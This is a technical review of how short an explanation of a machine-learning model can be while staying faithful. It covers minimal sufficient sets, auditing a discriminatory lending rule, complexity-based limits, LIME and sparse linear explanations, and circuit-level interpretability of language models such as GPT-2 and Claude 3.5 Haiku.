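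They address this by describing the input with fewer, more meaningful variables. When they explained a spam filter, they treated each email as about ten components, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence, rather than hundreds of words. That leaves few enough subsets for LENS to check. If the data has no such description, they think explaining individual predictions after the fact is unlikely to help much.

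This is good advice for an explanation given to an applicant. But a full search can produce a short list, such as the two minimal sets for the 10-point lender. If the search is impractical, we don't find out whether the full list has two entries or 184,756, so we can't tell how much a short explanation leaves out. This is a drawback even if the reader would never want to see the full list.

The argument is weakest for an auditor, who may need exactly the sets that the explanation omits. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with high debt and also refuses women who have no guarantor. A woman with high debt and no guarantor has two minimal sufficient sets for her refusal:

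- high debt
- being a woman, no guarantor

The smallest set that guarantees the refusal is "high debt". This explanation is true, but it hides the discrimination. A preference for short explanations makes the auditor's job harder in this case, because the discriminatory rule has one more condition than the non-discriminatory one.

The auditor can instead ask whether gender is relevant, that is, whether it appears in *any* minimal sufficient set. Because of the link between sufficient and contrastive sets, a variable appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive set. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, all the minimal contrastive sets of a decision tree can be found in polynomial time, so for trees the auditor can get an answer even when there are far too many sufficient sets to list.

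She can also look at more applicants. For a woman with low debt and no guarantor, the only minimal set includes her gender, so even the shortest explanation of that refusal would reveal the rule.

### Ten explanations for hundreds of images

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also combine explanations from many cases. They studied five image classifiers, using photographs of animals and objects and satellite images of land. Their variables are concepts rather than pixels, such as "harbour" or "forest", from vocabularies of 150 to 300 words. To remove a concept, they erase the direction that represents it in the model's internal activations. A minimal sufficient set is then a set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when all the others are erased.

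They looked for explanations of a *behaviour*, a group of images that the model treats in the same way, such as all the deer it correctly recognises or the lakes it mistakes for pasture. Each behaviour had up to 700 images.

Canizales and colleagues refer to thousands of explanations per image, counting both sufficient and contrastive sets. The averages in their results are mostly in the tens or hundreds, but one search found about 10,200 sufficient sets per image for the lakes. The true numbers may be higher because the searches were limited by time or set size.

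But for most of the behaviours they explored, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images. For the four they discuss in most detail, five or fewer were enough with at least one way of erasing concepts. This suggests that an analyst who wants an overview of what a model relies on can start with a short list instead of reading hundreds of sets for each of hundreds of images.

However, an image counts as covered if even one explanation on the list applies to it. If an image has 500 minimal sets, the list needs to include only one of them, so having many explanations per image makes it easier to cover all the images with a short list. The result doesn't show that the other 499 sets are unimportant, and an auditor looking for one particular concept could still miss it.

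Sets of one or two concepts also tended to apply to more images than larger sets did. Canizales and colleagues take this as support for parsimony and conclude that searching for large sets is unnecessary. The pattern may arise partly because there are more possible large sets than small ones. A vocabulary of 200 concepts has 19,900 pairs but 1,313,400 triples, and the study treats two sets as different if they differ in a single concept. Even if triples mattered just as much as pairs, each one would probably apply to fewer images.

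The short explanations could still reveal problems. "Fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations with the widest coverage for one model's correctly classified fields of annual crops. The model may be relying on something irrelevant, or the method may have matched the wrong word to a direction in the model's activations.

These sets also come with a weaker guarantee than strict sufficiency. Checking every combination of the other concepts would take far too long, so Canizales and colleagues assumed that if the model makes its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change it. Under that assumption, one run with all the other concepts erased is enough to check a set. They tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of tests for the lakes mistaken for pasture, but in only 53% for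 rivers that another model mistook for annual crops.

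## How short can an explanation be before it misrepresents the model?

A sufficient set can be short because it explains a single decision. An explanation that covers all of a model's decisions has to be long for most possible models, and we can prove this by counting.

### Most decision rules have no short description

A decision table for d yes-or-no variables has 2^d rows, so there are 2^(2^d) possible rules. If a code gives every rule its own string of bits, at least one rule needs a string of 2^d bits or more, because there are only 2^(2^d) − 1 shorter strings. That is 1,024 bits for ten variables and 1,048,576 bits, or about 131,000 characters, for 20.

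A better code can't change this by much, because there are so few short strings to assign to rules. Under any code, fewer than one rule in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than the table.

An explanation can be shorter if we allow some errors. If we copy out half of the table and give the more common answer for all of the other half, we get at least three quarters of the rows right with about half the bits. But for a random ten-variable rule, 170 bits are almost never enough to get that many rows right. Any fixed description does so with a probability below 2^−184, and there are fewer than 2^171 descriptions of 170 bits or less, so the chance that even one of them succeeds is less than one in 8,000.

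Unlike random rules, trained models can have short descriptions. The rule "Approve anyone who meets at least ten of these 20 conditions" gives the decision for every row of a table with more than a million rows. A logistic regression on the same 20 conditions has 21 numbers, which take up 672 bits at 32-bit precision, so its decisions can always be described in less than a thousandth of the table's length. Any model's file is a complete description of it, but a large neural network's file is far too long to read, and we can't determine by counting whether a much shorter description exists.

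### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter attached. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so it is useful for proofs but not for measuring real models.

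Shortest-program length is also a generous standard, because a program can describe some rules much more briefly than a list of scores can. For example, a very short program can check whether an odd number of ten conditions hold, but the Möbius list for that rule has 1,023 entries, and the rule's only sufficient set contains all ten conditions. If a model's shortest program is long, no list of scores or sets that fully determines the model can be much shorter.

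Rao treats an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f and returns the same kind of output. The complexity gap theorem states that if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. To prove this, suppose they agreed on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

The proof is short because the theorem is weak. The theorem would still hold if an explanation of a 20-variable lending model were right about 1,048,575 kinds of applicant and wrong only about one that never occurs in practice. It also doesn't rule out short, exact explanations of simple models. Rao points out that a simple function has an equally simple exact explanation, as our loan rule does.

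Rao makes a much stronger claim about random yes-or-no functions, that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of inputs and answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because copying three quarters of a large table and giving the more common answer for the remaining quarter gets at most an eighth of the inputs wrong. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

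For models with continuous inputs, Rao asks how long an explanation must be to stay within a given error. If the output can't change too quickly, we can divide the input space into small cubes and report the output at the centre of each. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the output changes no faster than the inputs do, and we accept errors of up to 0.1. A model with two variables then needs 64 cubes, and one with ten needs about a trillion. Rao argues that this exponential growth is unavoidable. That can't be true of every such model, because a weighted sum of ten variables may meet the same condition and takes only eleven numbers to describe.

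### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, also consider how well the model performs. They study models that assign probabilities to possible outputs, as language models do, and argue that four conditions can't all hold:

- **The task is complex.** Even given the input x, the shortest program that produces the right output y is long. Its length is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity C(y | x).
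- **The model performs well.** It gives the right output a high probability Q(y | x), so −log Q(y | x) is small.
- **People can interpret the explanation.** The proof uses only one consequence of this, that the explanation must be short.
- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program can recover the model's output probabilities from it to any desired precision.

If the explanation of the model's behaviour on x is ℓ bits long, then

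−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. Suzuki and Wang also prove a version that averages over inputs and outputs.

The idea comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the probabilities of the outputs can give the likely ones short codes, so that an output with probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits. A completely faithful explanation supplies those probabilities. The explanation followed by the code for y is therefore a recipe for producing y from x, and no such recipe can be shorter than C(y | x). The logarithm of ℓ accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

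Suppose the right answer to a prompt takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the model gives it a probability of 2^−2,000. If we ignore the constant, the explanation must be nearly 8,000 bits long, or about 1,000 characters. That is still easy to read, but the minimum would be much higher for a long report or a detailed image.

The theorem places no useful limit on how short an explanation of our lender's model can be. A program that produces the right loan decision only has to print "yes" or "no", so C(y | x) is tiny however complicated the model is. The theorem is useful only for models with long outputs.

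Even for those, complete faithfulness in this sense has little to do with understanding. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, a copy of the answer is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that prompt, but the reader learns nothing from it about why the model gave that answer.

The task also has to be complex in a way that the model can predict. A sequence of 1,000 coin tosses usually takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but "fair coin tosses" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best possible model, which gives every sequence a probability of 2^−1,000. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality implies nothing about length when −log Q is close to C, but say that this isn't generally the case. They can't calculate C for real tasks. They think writing text is complex enough because programs did it badly until large language models arrived,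 but they present this as support for a hypothesis, not proof.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. Where worse performance is acceptable, they suggest a simpler surrogate model with an exact, short explanation. They don't establish how unfaithful an explanation of a given length has to be, which a designer would most want to know.

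Rao, Suzuki and Wang all warn regulators against expecting explanations to be both simple and perfectly accurate. The European court doesn't seem to have required both in its ruling on credit assessments, since it didn't accept a detailed description of every step as an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a different kind of obstacle, because it applies even to a model with one variable, where length isn't the problem.

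### Penalties and budgets

Most explanation methods are not meant to describe the whole model. Covert and colleagues describe a score for each variable as a detailed summary of the value function v, and a single set of variables as a coarser one, in which each variable is either in or out. From simplest to most complete, the options are a single set, a score for each variable, and the whole of v.

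Within each format, a method can limit length with a penalty or a budget. To choose a set S, for example, some methods maximise v(S) − λ|S|, which charges λ for each variable. Others look for the best set of exactly k variables. For the loan, a budget gives these results:

| Variables allowed | Best set | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | steady income | 10 |
| 2 | low debt, guarantor | 20 |
| 3 | all three | 60 |

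The best single variable isn't in the best pair, so a reader who asks for a slightly longer explanation gets a completely different one. The penalty never selects either of these sets. It selects all three variables if λ is below 20 and none if λ is above 20.

LIME, published in 2016 by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, was an early method that limited the number of scores. It fits a simple additive model to the outputs for altered versions of the input. Covert and colleagues write its objective as minimising

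Σ π(S) ( b₀ + Σ b(i) − v(S) )² + Ω(b)

where the outer sum runs over all subsets S and the inner one over the variables in S. The weights π(S) determine how much each subset counts. The term Ω(b) is the complexity penalty, often proportional to the sum of the absolute scores, which pushes small scores to exactly zero. Like the λ in iSHAP, the size of this penalty is up to the analyst. LIME can also use a fixed budget of k variables.

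If every row of the loan table counts equally and there is no penalty, the best score for each variable is 17.5 points. The fit with a budget of k is as follows.

| Variables allowed | Predicted score for our applicant | R² over the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 31.25 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.66 |

Because the three scores are equal, the choice among the variables is arbitrary if the explanation can include only one or two. A penalty on absolute scores shrinks all three equally until they reach zero together. Even with no limit on length, the explanation's prediction for our applicant is 20 points too low, because scores for single variables can't express interactions.

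### What five terms can achieve

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) used real data to measure the effect of a strict limit on explanation length. Their *probabilistic linear explanations* describe an input as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "income of at least 65,000", and give weights to at most k of them. The weighted facts must add up exactly to the model's prediction. SHAP scores have a similar property, but lose it if we keep only the five largest.

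Koriche and colleagues test an explanation on cases near the original input, which they generate by changing each fact at random. In the main experiments, each fact had about a 27% chance of changing. They use two measures:

- **Fidelity error** is the average squared difference between the explanation's total and the model's output over all the nearby cases, divided by four.
- **Relevance error** covers only the nearby cases that have the same total as the original input. It measures how much the model's outputs for them differ from the original output. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of these cases that get the opposite decision.

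Suppose the loan cut-off is 20 points, all combinations of facts are equally common, and the explanation uses only low debt. Its relevance error is then one half, because the lender refuses half of the applicants with low debt. If we give equal weight to low debt and the guarantor, the error falls to 0.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks in the worst case, so Koriche and colleagues minimise fidelity error instead. They prove that, with five facts and these settings, an explanation that adds up to the prediction has a relevance error at most 4.8 times its fidelity error. At least a fifth of the nearby cases share all five facts with the original input, so the explanation gives them the same total. If the model often gave different outputs for these cases, the explanation would be wrong about them and its fidelity error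 would be higher.

Koriche and colleagues trained a neural network on each of 16 public datasets, which had between 12 and 1,652 facts per input. They explained ten of each network's predictions with a budget of five, using 5,000 nearby cases for each prediction. One of their methods uses an exact solver, which can prove that it has found the best fit but often hit its two-minute limit on larger datasets. The other method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights and keeps the best five, gave nearly identical results in about a tenth of a second. The table compares the exact solver with LIME on seven of the datasets. The first four have yes-or-no outputs.

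| Dataset | Facts | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
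| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

Five facts were enough to explain the credit approvals well. Fewer than 1% of the nearby cases that matched the explanation got a different decision. With explanations of the same length on Nomao, more than a fifth did, so a reader who relied on them would often be wrong. This suggests that setting the same length limit for all models is a bad idea.

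LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver on 14 of the 16 datasets but a higher relevance error on 15. It can fit nearby cases better on average because its scores don't have to add up to the prediction being explained, and they did not in any of the 160 tasks. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no tasks, their total differed from the prediction by more than 1, on a scale where yes is +1 and no is −1. An explanation can therefore be fairly accurate about nearby cases and still misrepresent the case the reader asked about.

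The comparison favours Koriche and colleagues' methods, because they designed these with relevance in mind but ran LIME at its default settings. The nearby cases can also be impossible, because each numerical variable becomes several facts, one per range of values, and changing these independently can put an applicant in two income brackets at once.

Koriche and colleagues also varied the budget from one to eight facts on four datasets. The relevance error of their own methods fell with every additional fact. Using more nearby cases stopped helping somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000. The remaining error came from using only five terms in a weighted sum, and more data can't remove it.

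### A simple formula that hides a variable

A good average fit doesn't guarantee that a short explanation has the right structure. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, give an example from *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data and usually penalises long formulas. On a standard artificial benchmark called Friedman #2, the search always returned

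x₁x₂

which fits the data with an R² of 0.997. Mayrhuber and colleagues give the true formula as

√( x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))² )

The short formula leaves out x₀ and x₃. This makes little difference when x₁x₂ is large. But if x₂ is 0, the short formula gives 0, while the true value is at least as large as x₀. Someone who read only the short formula would conclude that x₀ never matters.

The study then had one language model explain each formula in words and another try to reconstruct the formula from the explanation. The first model started with a sentence about the overall trend and added detail until the reconstructed formula gave nearly the same values as the original on 200 test inputs. All 50 runs on Friedman #2 succeeded, so the verbal explanations were faithful to the short formula, but the structure had already been lost when the search chose that formula.

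Across all five datasets, 84% of the 250 runs succeeded, and most of these needed only the second of five levels of detail. On one dataset, 90% of runs succeeded even though the formulas fitted the data badly, with an R² of 0.12 to 0.30. The check therefore tests only whether the words match the formula. Mayrhuber and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the short explanations are useful to people.

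The same problem can arise when a simple surrogate explains a complicated model. If the true formula were the model, x₁x₂ would be an excellent surrogate by R², but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the model does when x₂ is close to 0.

### Can a longer explanation be less faithful?

If we could always find the best explanation within a length limit, raising the limit would never increase the error, because every explanation allowed under a limit of five terms is also allowed under a limit of ten. Rao proves this for Kolmogorov complexity, and the argument works for any fixed format and measure of error.

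Koriche and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a looser limit can improve fidelity. They replaced the limit on the number of terms with a limit on the total size of the weights, which allows many terms with small weights. For Credit Approval, this reduced the fidelity error on the sampled cases only from 0.107 to 0.090. For Cancer Drug Response, it reduced the error from 0.018 to 0.003, but the explanations averaged about 1,413 terms.

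Methods don't always find the best explanation, so a longer one can be less faithful to the model. Koriche and colleagues also tested MAPLE, an older method with no limit on the number of terms. On Credit Approval, its fidelity error was 0.284, compared with 0.107 for the five-term explanations. Its error was higher than theirs on eight of the 16 datasets, although on one of these it used only a single term. MAPLE's explanations were usually longer than five terms, and on several datasets they were also less faithful.

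A longer explanation isn't always more accurate or informative either. The loan's six pair scores are less accurate than the three entries of its Möbius list. And for an approval at 20 points, naming low debt and the guarantor shows our applicant that the lender would have approved her without a steady income, which three Shapley values of 20 don't show.

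## Does the same conflict arise when explaining a network's internal parts?

The explanations so far relate a model's output to its inputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead try to work out which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. These parts might be single neurons or *attention heads*, the components of a language model that move information between word positions. A *circuit* is a small set of parts that is thought to carry out one behaviour.

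The parts now take the place of the variables. Researchers can switch off any set of parts and measure what the model still does, which gives a value function over sets of parts. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10^43 different sets.

### A circuit of 26 heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measured how strongly the model favours "Mary" over "John" by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

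They explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This is another removal convention, and they chose it partly because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results.

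Write F(S) for the average logit difference when only the heads in S work normally, M for all the heads and C for the circuit. Wang and colleagues set three tests:

- *Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M).
- *Completeness* requires F(C without K) to be close to F(M without K) for every subset K of the circuit.
- *Minimality* requires that, for each head in the circuit, there is some set K of the other heads such that removing the head as well as K makes a large difference to the circuit.

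The loan example shows why faithfulness isn't enough. At a cut-off of 10 points, our applicant qualifies through her steady income alone, or through low debt together with a guarantor. "Steady income" is a faithful explanation of the approval, but if we remove her steady income, nothing is left of the explanation and the lender still approves her. Similarly, a circuit can be one of several minimal sufficient sets, and a complete explanation must include the others.

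GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect the backups exist because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

The circuit did fairly well on the faithfulness test. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of the full model's performance. But a full completeness test would have to check all 67,108,864 subsets of the 26 heads, which would take more than two years at one second per subset. Wang and colleagues therefore tested ten random subsets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten subsets from a greedy search that picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

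The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently after losing the same heads. The subsets that produced these large gaps usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what those subsets had in common.

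A simpler circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the larger circuit, left out the backup heads among others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the larger circuit on this measure. This may be because it also left out two heads that push the model towards the wrong name, so the effects of some omissions cancelled out. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

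Minimality is easier to establish than completeness. A circuit fails the completeness test if even one subset gives a bad result, so sampling subsets can refute completeness but can't prove it. To pass the minimality test, the circuit needs only one suitable subset K for each head. Wang and colleagues found one for every head, though for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

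The incomplete explanation still made a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

### Different tests find different parts

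Later work on completeness has tried to avoid going through every subset. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) separates three ways in which parts can combine, using two kinds of intervention. *Noising* disrupts a part in a working model, and *denoising* restores a part in a disrupted one. With two parts, the results should look like this:

| How the parts combine | Disrupt one part | Restore one part |
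|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | the behaviour disappears | nothing changes |
| OR (either is enough) | nothing changes | the behaviour returns |
| ADDER (effects add up) | the behaviour weakens | the behaviour partly returns |

Researchers who use only noising will miss OR combinations, so they won't notice backups. The two interventions correspond to the quick check for Shapley values, which compares what a variable adds when it comes last and when it comes first.

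Researchers who use both tests can still miss a part if they test only one part at a time. At a cut-off of 10, removing our applicant's low debt does not change the decision, because she still has a steady income. Restoring low debt alone does not change it either, because she then has no guarantor. Yet low debt belongs to one of the two minimal sufficient sets.

The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a part. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025), many neurons inside components that coarser methods identify as important are irrelevant. Searching by neuron can therefore remove neurons that a circuit of whole components would keep, although a list of neurons may have more entries than a list of heads.

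The explanation also depends on which sentences the researchers use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits for the name task on versions of the task other than those used to find them, such as sentences in the passive or with a third person. With circuits limited to 5% of the model's connections, a single circuit's faithfulness score often changed sign between versions. So there may be no single short explanation of how GPT-2 completes such sentences, even if we ignore backups.

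In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the set of parts of a given size that best reproduces a language model's output on an input. They find that a small set, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely next words. This is encouraging for short explanations, but these probabilities are only part of what the model computes.

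### Scoring interactions between heads

Researchers found the 26 heads through a detailed manual investigation. Butler and colleagues instead treated attention heads as variables and used ProxySPEX, which learns interactions from a random sample of masked runs. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and worked with three layers at a time, so each analysis covered 96 heads and about 8 × 10^28 subsets.

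Butler and colleagues defined the value of a subset of heads as the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history when the other heads in those layers output zero. They measured this for 5,000 random subsets, at about 1.7 seconds each, and used the estimated interactions to choose which heads to keep. They then tested the reduced models on the 111 remaining questions.

They tried this with the first three, middle three and last three layers, keeping three different numbers of heads. In every case, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both those chosen from single scores and the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the effects in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. A list with one score per head would therefore leave out more about the last layers than about the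 first.

The test set covers one subject and is so small that each question is worth almost a percentage point. The experiment also tests only whether the chosen heads are enough to answer the questions. Like a faithful circuit, a good set of heads can leave out backups that the full model has.

### Pruning attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers explain one prompt at a time, but in much more detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) break the model's activity into *features*, learned patterns that often match a recognisable concept. They train a second network to imitate the layers between the attention layers, with only a few features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

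An *attribution graph* then shows how the active features affect each other and the output. It also contains error nodes, which stand for whatever the second network failed to imitate. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically reduces the nodes by a factor of 10 and the connections by a factor of 500, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

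The reported figures are for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning loses more per node as the graph shrinks. Going from 236 nodes to 137 loses about 0.0004 per node removed, whereas going from 55 to 27 loses about 0.004, ten times as much. There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand to balance keeping the important paths against keeping the graph to a manageable size.

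Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which is too many to take in, so the researchers group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because, for this prompt, it matters only that the word begins with D.

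Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". The completeness scores therefore apply to graphs that few people would read in full, rather than to the diagrams people do read.

A more complete set of features can also make the explanation harder to shorten. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. The features also became more specific as the second network grew. A smaller network might provide more general features but would capture less of what the model does.

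The graph omits some information however little the researchers prune, because they hold the model's attention fixed. It shows what information moved between words but not why. When the model correctly picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Including attention would mean attributing it to *pairs* of features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

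### Building a network with shorter circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of pruning its explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a model to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

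They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a given level of performance. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It detects the opening quotation mark, records its type and copies that to the end of the string.

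The researchers checked that each circuit still did its task with everything else switched off, and that the model did badly with only the circuit switched off. The second check is the case of Wang and colleagues' completeness test where the subset K is the whole circuit. It would reveal a separate backup for the whole task, but not necessarily a backup for just some of the circuit's parts.

Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model fail. Gao and colleagues confirmed that this happens in the full sparse model, and found that long lists also make ordinary models of similar ability fail. This short explanation was detailed enough to predict a failure that the researchers hadn't seen.

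But for a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They say that sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and use, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also have preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one.

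They also point out that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, and each took about a day.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the total. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9% of the weights count as explained before anyone examines a non-zero one. Reading a separate explanation for each of ten million non-zero weights would take almost four months at one second each, and the reader still wouldn't learn how the weights work together.

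### Paying for length with a weaker guarantee

Compact proofs make an explanation's length measurable by turning the explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small models that find the largest of several numbers. They used what they knew about how each model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

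Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees. To see why, suppose a lender's model gives each of 20 conditions a weight and approves any applicant whose met conditions have weights totalling 9.5 or more. We want to prove that it approves exactly those applicants who meet at least ten conditions. The longest proof runs the model on all 1,048,576 combinations of conditions and gives an exact answer.

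A much shorter proof uses only the fact that every weight is between 0.9 and 1.1. Anyone who meets 11 or more conditions then has at least 9.9 points, and anyone who meets eight or fewer has at most 8.8. The proof can't settle the cases with nine or ten conditions, so it guarantees the rule for only 66% of the combinations.

If we understand the model better, we can have both a short proof and a strong guarantee. If we also know that the ten smallest weights add up to 9.6 and the nine largest to 9.4, a few additions prove the rule for every combination. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model can shorten proofs about it. They also suggest grading an explanation's faithfulness by the strength of the guarantee.

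The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation usually leaves small errors with no pattern that can be used in a proof, so the proof has to allow for all of them going in the worst direction. These worst cases compound from one step to the next, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case might help. Their models had a single attention layer, so the method was still far from a proof about a modern language model.

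### Counting the bits

Description-length accounts add the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the number needed to correct its mistakes and recover what the model does.

Suppose a 100-bit rule gets 50 of the lender's 1,048,576 combinations wrong. Naming one combination takes 20 bits, so the corrections take 1,000 bits and the total is 1,100. A 400-bit rule with 10 mistakes needs 200 bits of corrections, for a total of 600, so the longer rule is better by this standard.

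Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use the same two quantities differently. They set a limit on how unfaithful an explanation may be, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit. If 50 mistakes are acceptable, this method picks the 100-bit rule. Whoever sets the limit therefore decides how much an explanation may leave out, much as an analyst does by choosing λ in iSHAP.

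Gauderis and colleagues' framework further divides the complexity of an explanation into two parts: the length of the description of the components and their connections, and the difficulty of relating those components to concepts that people understand. Breaking a model into smaller pieces can make each piece simpler but take longer to describe how the pieces connect, and a very concise description can use pieces that mean nothing to a reader. Under their *parsimony criterion*, a more compressed description gives a more parsimonious explanation only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in the difficulty of relating the components to familiar concepts.

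The criterion follows almost directly from defining the total as a sum. It's hard to apply because nobody has a general way to measure the second part. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. This is true but assumes the link between brevity and understanding that we want to test. They acknowledge that mathematical simplicity doesn't guarantee human understanding, and present the link as a conjecture.

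They have a better reason for optimism about the network's wiring. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken into a polynomial number of steps, each of which depends on only a few variables. For example, the Möbius list for whether an odd number of ten conditions hold has 1,023 entries, but we can calculate the answer in nine steps, each combining one more condition with the result so far. A description of internal steps can be much shorter than a list of input sets because it can reuse intermediate results.

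But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the steps in a trained network, or to tell whether the network uses them. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many to read.

### When a program reads the explanation

A long explanation is acceptable if a program can read it and the person needs only the result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs in this way. A verifier program takes the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The person reads one number and doesn't have to follow the proof. If the verifier is correct, a bad explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

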